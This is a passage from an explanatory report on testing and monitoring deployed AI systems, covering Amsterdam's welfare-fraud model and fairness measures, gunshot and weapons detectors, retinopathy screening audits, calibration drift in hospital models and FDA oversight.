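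Human review reduces the risk of wrongful arrest but does not remove it. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches. A few months later, Wilding and Booth reported that police had arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective facial recognition software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

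Amsterdam's welfare office investigates some applications for benefits more closely than others. Investigators can ask for bank statements, call applicants in for meetings and visit their homes, so an unnecessary investigation can be distressing. The city built a model called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate. It set three aims beforehand:

- The office should investigate fewer applicants, and a larger share of those investigations should end in rejection.
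- The model should not be biased against vulnerable groups.
- The model should do better than caseworkers.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives a detailed account of the project. The journalists designed their own tests, which the city ran on its confidential records before sending back the totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the overall findings.

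The model used 15 pieces of information, none of which was gender or ethnic background. Its method, an explainable boosting machine, lets staff see how much each piece adds to an applicant's score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, another investigated it, and a third decided on the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

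### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city had to decide what "no bias" meant. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model:

| | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that the model flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
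| Share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the first three measures, the model is harder on people without Dutch citizenship. On the last, it is harder on Dutch citizens, because a larger share of the flags against them are wrong. Both can be true because the two groups had different rates of cases labelled "worth investigating", about 47% for Dutch citizens and 60% for the others. For any group:

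Wrongly flagged share of innocent people = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [w ÷ (1 − w)] × sensitivity

Here p is the share of the group worth investigating and w is the share of flags that are wrong. If p differs between two groups, an imperfect model with the same w and sensitivity for both must flag a different share of innocent people in each. The labels came from caseworkers, so part of the difference in p could reflect bias in earlier investigations.

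Amsterdam chose the second measure in the table, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags, because it considered unjustified investigations the main harm and thought all groups should bear this burden equally. An office can also calculate this measure by investigating only the people the model flags, whereas the third measure requires knowing which unflagged applicants were innocent too.

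### A test without consequences, then a pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the applications it flagged, but the results had no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

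Caseworkers had biases too, but different ones. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and somewhat less likely to wrongly investigate people with a foreign nationality than people with only a Dutch one. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between nationality and suspicion in the training data, which made the model less likely to use information that stood in for nationality.

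After the correction, the model wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants in the existing data. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch citizens and other applicants, and the model's bias against full-time parents grew. The city had tried to correct only the bias related to nationality.

In the summer of 2023, the city used the revised model on all incoming applications for about three months, this time with real consequences. It missed all three aims:

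- The office mostly investigated more people instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed.
- The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than other applicants.
- It was no clear improvement on the caseworkers.

The last comparison was also weaker than it could have been. The model had completely replaced the caseworkers' first check, so the city could compare it only with their past performance. Randomly assigning half the applications to caseworkers would have allowed a direct comparison.

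In November 2023, the city announced that it would not continue the project, even though it had spent years on it. The pilot had clearly fallen short of the three aims the city had set. Those aims specified directions rather than numbers, so a slight improvement might have led to a long argument about whether the pilot had succeeded.

### Why the model flagged too many people

The city trained the model on past investigations, mostly of applications that a caseworker had already found suspicious. More than 50% of the training cases were labeled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of all applicants. The model therefore learned to assign probabilities from a group with a far higher share of cases worth investigating than the group the city used it on.

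The rule given earlier for a change in outcome rates shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of the training cases were worth investigating (odds of 1), but only 7% of new applications were (odds of 0.075). An applicant at the cut-off of 0.56 had odds of 1.27 in the training data. Multiplying by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, so the model would flag applicants with only about a 9% chance of needing an investigation. To flag only those with a chance of 56% or more, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

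This calculation is only illustrative. It assumes that nothing else differed between the two groups and that the 7% whom caseworkers flagged were the right share. Past investigations are also a selected group, so their records can mislead for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of selective outcomes.

Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could easily have raised the cut-off. That would have meant fewer investigations, but it might not have corrected the reversed bias. Nobody knows why the bias reversed. The city may have over-corrected for a pattern that was weaker among new applicants, or the new applicants may have differed in some other way. Chance could also explain part of the reversal, since there were only a few months of data.

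The test without consequences had alerted the city to bias in the original model. But the city then changed the model and judged the new version on data it had already studied. A second test without consequences, on new applications, might have revealed both the excess flags and the reversed bias before any applicant went through an unnecessary investigation.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

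New York City tested Evolv's AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. The police department reported that 2,749 scans produced 118 false alarms and found 12 knives but no guns. About 4% of scans were false alarms, and about 9% of alarms were for a knife. At that rate, scanning a million passengers would produce about 43,000 false alarms.

The police published these counts without a pass mark, so readers cannot tell from the results alone whether the pilot succeeded. The scanners' sensitivity is also unknown, because the counts would be the same whether nobody who passed through had a gun or the scanners missed one. The police could have measured sensitivity by sending officers through with unloaded guns, much as the Cambridge researchers sent actors past the cameras in Essex.

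### AI prescribing in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. Another company's system could already renew prescriptions for almost 200 drugs in the state.

According to Becker's Hospital Review, physicians' supervision of Nolla's system loosens in stages. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the system's decisions after they are made, and from then on they check only a weekly sample. The stages depend on the number of patients, not on measured accuracy.

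Counting patients ensures that physicians review a reasonable number of cases before they step back. If they found no errors in the first 100, the true error rate would probably be below 3%, and if they found none in 500, below 0.6%. But a patient count does not determine what should happen if they find five errors in the first 100. The state could add a rule, such as extending full review whenever physicians change more than two of the first 100 prescriptions. It could also ask physicians to choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the system's choice, since a doctor who is shown a reasonable prescription may approve it without considering whether another would be better.

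## Audits and monitoring of systems in use

In Utah, physicians will eventually check only a weekly sample of the AI system's prescriptions. Any system that stays in use for years needs a similar arrangement, because it is impractical to determine the correct answer for every case. How much people learn from the checks depends mainly on which cases they review.

### Counting what the system missed

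Staff usually investigate the cases a system flags, since they have to act on those anyway. As in the earlier example of benefit claims, their findings are enough to calculate positive predictive value but not sensitivity, which also depends on the cases the system missed.

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people and flags 1,000, of whom 600 have the disease, giving a positive predictive value of 60%. Its sensitivity is 95% if it missed another 30 people with the disease, but only 50% if it missed another 600. Staff who checked only the flagged people would see the same results in both cases.

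They can estimate the misses by also checking a random sample of the 9,000 unflagged people. If they check 500 and find 5 with the disease, each person in the sample stands for 18, so the program probably missed about 90. Its sensitivity is then about 600 out of 690, or 87%. With only 5 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. Checking 2,000 people and finding 20 cases would narrow that range to between 81% and 92%. Many organisations skip this check, probably because most of the people checked turn out to be healthy.

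Auditors also need to know the correct answer for each case they sample. Experts can regrade images at any time, but if a system predicts an event, auditors have to wait to see whether it happens. For the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, staff knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient clinics took two to eight weeks. A fault in the outpatient system could therefore affect patients for two months before anyone could measure it.

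### Regrading photographs in southern India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, have screened patients with Google's retinopathy program since 2019. Clinics refer a patient if the program finds moderate or worse retinopathy or swelling of the central retina in either eye, or if it cannot read the photographs.

About once every three months, researchers randomly selected around 400 photographs from everywhere the program was used. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* gives the results for Aravind, where the sample was about 1% of patients. It covers one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, up to July 2023. Three American ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the researchers kept only those on which all three reached consensus.

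| | Severe or proliferative retinopathy | Any sight-threatening disease, including swelling of the central retina |
|---|---|---|
| Share of readable photographs | 3.7% | 10.1% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 95.9% |
| Specificity | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Positive predictive value | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| Cases the program would not refer | 0% | 3.7% |

Accuracy was at least as good as in the earlier prospective study in Thailand, where sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91%.

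Under the clinics' rules, the program's results would have led to a referral for all 146 patients with severe or proliferative disease, including four it graded as moderate, because moderate disease also required a referral. The published figures imply that the program could not read the photographs of about 12 other such patients, whom the researchers left out of the 97% sensitivity figure. Counting those 12 as misses would lower sensitivity to about 89%, although the clinics would have referred them too.

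The sample contained no missed referrals among 146 patients, but there could still have been some among the 600,000 people screened. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The researchers estimate that at least 22,200 people with severe or proliferative disease have been referred, and 2% of that would be about 440 people. The sample did include missed cases of sight-threatening disease, which scale up to roughly 2,000 people. Ophthalmologists may have caught many of these, because they also examined patients at the hospital sites and remotely reviewed cases from the smaller vision centres.

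The method probably favoured the program a little, because the researchers excluded photographs on which experts could not agree, and those are likely to be hard for software too. The graders also saw the same photographs as the program, so neither could detect disease outside the picture.

### What kept the accuracy high

Google had trained the program partly on images from Indian hospitals. In *Performance of a Deep-Learning Algorithm vs Manual Grading for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy*, Rajan, Wu and colleagues (2019) had tested it on 3,049 patients at Aravind and another Indian eye hospital. Its sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 89% to 93%, depending on the site and the version.

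Clinic staff also took up to three photographs of each eye and used eye drops to widen the pupils if none was readable. The program rejected 21% of the photographs in the sample, compared with 13% for the ophthalmologists. Rejecting more photographs raises accuracy on the rest but sends more people to a specialist unnecessarily, especially older people. About a third of patients over 60 had unreadable photographs.

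Another program did much worse in India under harder conditions. In *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*, field workers with little training went from house to house and photographed people's eyes with a handheld camera without widening their pupils. The developers had built the program on photographs of widened pupils. It correctly identified 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged for referral needed one.

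The two programs differ in too many ways to show how much the photographs mattered. Google's score is also high partly because its main measure was severe disease, which most retinopathy programs detect well, as the London comparison showed. But preparation and good photographs are the most plausible reasons that accuracy held up after launch.

### New York's gunshot detectors

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire. When its software flags a possible shot, an employee of SoundThinking, the company formerly called ShotSpotter, reviews the recording and decides whether to alert the police. New York has more than 2,000 of the sensors, and its police department had paid the company $45.4 million by June 2023.

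From March 2022, the contract required ShotSpotter to detect 90% of outdoor gunfire in the areas it covered. According to the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, the police and the company calculated the score like this:

Score = alerts ÷ (alerts + missed incidents + false negatives)

Missed incidents are confirmed shootings that the sensors did not detect. False negatives are shootings that the sensors detected but the software or an employee dismissed as some other noise.

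The formula resembles sensitivity, except that its numerator includes every alert rather than only the correct ones. Each false alarm therefore adds one to both the numerator and the denominator, which raises the score.

Manhattan had 105 alerts, 25 missed incidents and 5 false negatives in February 2022, the month before the target took effect. The score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If ShotSpotter had also sent 200 false alerts, the score would have been 305 ÷ 335, or 91%, and the company would have met the target without detecting any more shootings. There is no evidence that the company did anything like this, but the target gave it no reason to avoid false alarms.

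ShotSpotter scored below its 90% target in Manhattan in eight months of 2022 but usually met it in the other boroughs. The company blamed noise and dense buildings in Harlem, and it moved and replaced sensors. If a borough's score was below the target in at least two months of a quarter, the city received a credit worth two weeks of that borough's fees. The police claimed credits for two quarters of 2022. Even if the system had failed every quarter, the company would have lost only eight weeks of fees a year, or about 15%.

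By the first half of 2023, the score was above 90% in all five boroughs. Over the same months, police confirmed only 8% to 13% of alerts as shootings, down from 20% in July 2022 and 17% that September. Sending alerts on weaker evidence would cause the score to rise and a smaller share of alerts to be confirmed. Better-placed sensors and the change of season could also explain these changes.

### What an unconfirmed alert means

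The auditors looked most closely at June 2023, when police responded to 940 alerts:

| Result of the first investigation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

The auditors recommended that the police not renew the ShotSpotter contract, which was due to expire in December 2024, without a more thorough evaluation. The police disagreed, saying that losing ShotSpotter might endanger the public and that an evaluation before the renewal was not feasible. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained.

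The company and the police also objected to the 13% figure. SoundThinking's *Misinformation in the NYC Comptroller’s Report* argues that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false, because people who fire guns leave the scene and often pick up their shell casings. The police added that evidence sometimes turns up later, although they do not record when this happens.

They are right that 13% is only a lower limit. If every unconfirmed alert was real gunfire, 893 of the 940 alerts were correct, or 95%. The true figure could be almost anywhere between 13% and 95%. SoundThinking cites an outside review that found more than 97% accuracy across all its customers, but New York's figure for June 2023 could be close to that only if nearly all the unconfirmed alerts were real.

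SoundThinking also says that people report fewer than 20% of gunshots to 911, the emergency number, but this argument could lower ShotSpotter's own score. Police learn of the shootings that ShotSpotter misses mainly from 911 calls and patrols. If 80% of the missed shootings also went unreported, the 30 known misses in Manhattan in February 2022 would represent about 150. Even if all 105 alerts were correct, ShotSpotter would then have detected only 41% of the gunfire.

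The police could measure sensitivity directly by firing test shots at known times and places. To find out how many unconfirmed alerts are real, they could follow up a random sample for several months and ask independent experts to classify the recordings without knowing what officers had found.

ShotSpotter may be worth having even if many of its alerts are false. Nobody called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, so the police might not have known about them otherwise. Assuming one officer attended each alert, officers spent about 427 hours that month investigating alerts they could not confirm, or 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings. They reached the scene 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call about outdoor shots. The police say the real advantage is larger because people hesitate before calling.

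### Recalibration in San José

San José, California, began testing a different system, from Flock Safety, in February 2023. Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024) reports that the system sent 123 alerts in the first four months. The city confirmed 50% as gunfire and 34% as false alarms, which leaves about 16% undetermined. After Flock recalibrated its sensors in July 2023, 81% of alerts were confirmed gunfire, 7% were false alarms and 12% were undetermined.

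The undetermined alerts matter much less in San José than in New York. The share of correct alerts was between 50% and 66% before the recalibration and between 81% and 93% after it, so it rose regardless of how many undetermined alerts were real. The city could see the problem because it had classified most alerts as real or false. According to Wired, San José appears to be the only city that requires its police to publish such figures.

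These figures still measure positive predictive value. If Flock made the sensors less sensitive to noise, the sensors may also have missed more gunshots, and missed gunshots do not appear in a count of alerts.

### How accuracy declines over time

The Indian figures combine more than four years of screening, so a gradual decline might not show in the average. Kopanitsa compared the four hospital systems' performance before launch, in their first six months and afterwards. Nobody changed the models or their cut-offs during the study.

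| What the system predicts | AUROC: before launch, first six months, later | Calibration slope: before launch, first six months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

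A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Suppose the average patient has a 9% risk and the system predicts this correctly. With a slope of 0.71, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of about 34%, and one with a predicted risk of 2% has an actual risk of about 3%. Staff who respond to every prediction above 50% would respond to more patients than they intended.

For the first two systems, calibration worsened within six months while AUROC barely changed. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The scan-based system had the best calibration of the four by the end but the largest fall in AUROC.

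In the first two systems, the missing inputs linked to this loss of calibration were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes.

The two systems with the worst calibration warned staff about patients who might soon deteriorate. Staff may also have caused some of the apparent decline by acting on these warnings and preventing some of the predicted outcomes. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem in general, but the study cannot distinguish this effect from a real loss of accuracy.

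The study also excluded systems that developers had retrained or whose cut-offs had changed, so the results show what can happen to systems that nobody adjusts. Well-maintained systems may do better.

### Alarms and stopping rules

Software can count missing inputs as it makes each prediction, long before the outcome is known. It can also track the share of people flagged, which would quickly have revealed the fault that made the Toronto kidney model flag everyone. Neither figure measures accuracy, but both are easy to collect and can help staff decide when to investigate.

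An alarm based on accuracy itself is slower. If a hospital regrades 400 photographs a quarter, and severe disease is as common as at Aravind, about 13 will show it. Suppose the alarm sounds when the program misses three or more of the 13. If the program's true sensitivity were 97%, the hospital would get a false alarm in fewer than 1% of quarters. But if sensitivity fell to 85%, the alarm would sound in only about 31%, so the hospital would wait nearly ten months on average to find out. Checking more photographs likely to show disease would shorten the wait, as long as the auditors adjust for the uneven sampling.

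Hospitals also need to decide beforehand how they will respond to an alarm. Kopanitsa recommends linking each warning sign to a response, such as an investigation, a new cut-off or suspending the system. For example, a hospital could adopt a stopping rule that requires it to switch the program off if its estimated sensitivity is below 85% in two consecutive quarters, and to keep it off until it passes a new test.

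### Repairing a system in use

Recalibration with recent outcomes is often the easiest repair. It could restore the intensive care system's calibration slope to about 1, but the system's AUROC would stay at 0.78 because it would still rank patients in the same order. If laboratory results are arriving late, fixing the delay would be better. Recalibration can also do harm, as described earlier, if the predictions look too high only because doctors are acting on them.

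Retraining can improve the ranking too, but the retrained model needs a new test. In the United States, manufacturers generally need to make a new submission to the FDA for a significant change. A 2022 law offers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025.

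A good plan is much like a target set before a trial, because the manufacturer commits to a test and a required level of performance before the new version exists. But the plan is only as good as the test, and according to the Indian study, an update meant to improve a program can make it worse. Regrading a random sample of new cases after each update would help catch this.

### What the FDA has asked for

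Since 2025, the FDA has asked many questions about monitoring but has added few requirements. Its January 2025 draft guidance, quoted in HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*, says manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring performance after launch. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the coming year.

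In September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure AI performance in use, what triggers a closer look and how they respond to a decline. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says tests on old data and static benchmarks are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It also says it is not guidance and proposes no change in policy.

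Manufacturers largely argued against new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes their view that the existing quality rules, which cover complaints and faulty products, are enough. These rules do reveal some errors. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) reports that diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common reason for recalls of AI devices. But patients can't complain about a missed diagnosis if they don't know they have the disease.

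Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment. In August 2026, the agency also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and requested feedback on it (FDA, 2026). The paper asks about monitoring, among other topics, and, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, drew more than 500 comments.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use (ECRI, 2026). ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating the devices, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's Marcus Schabacker also advised hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.
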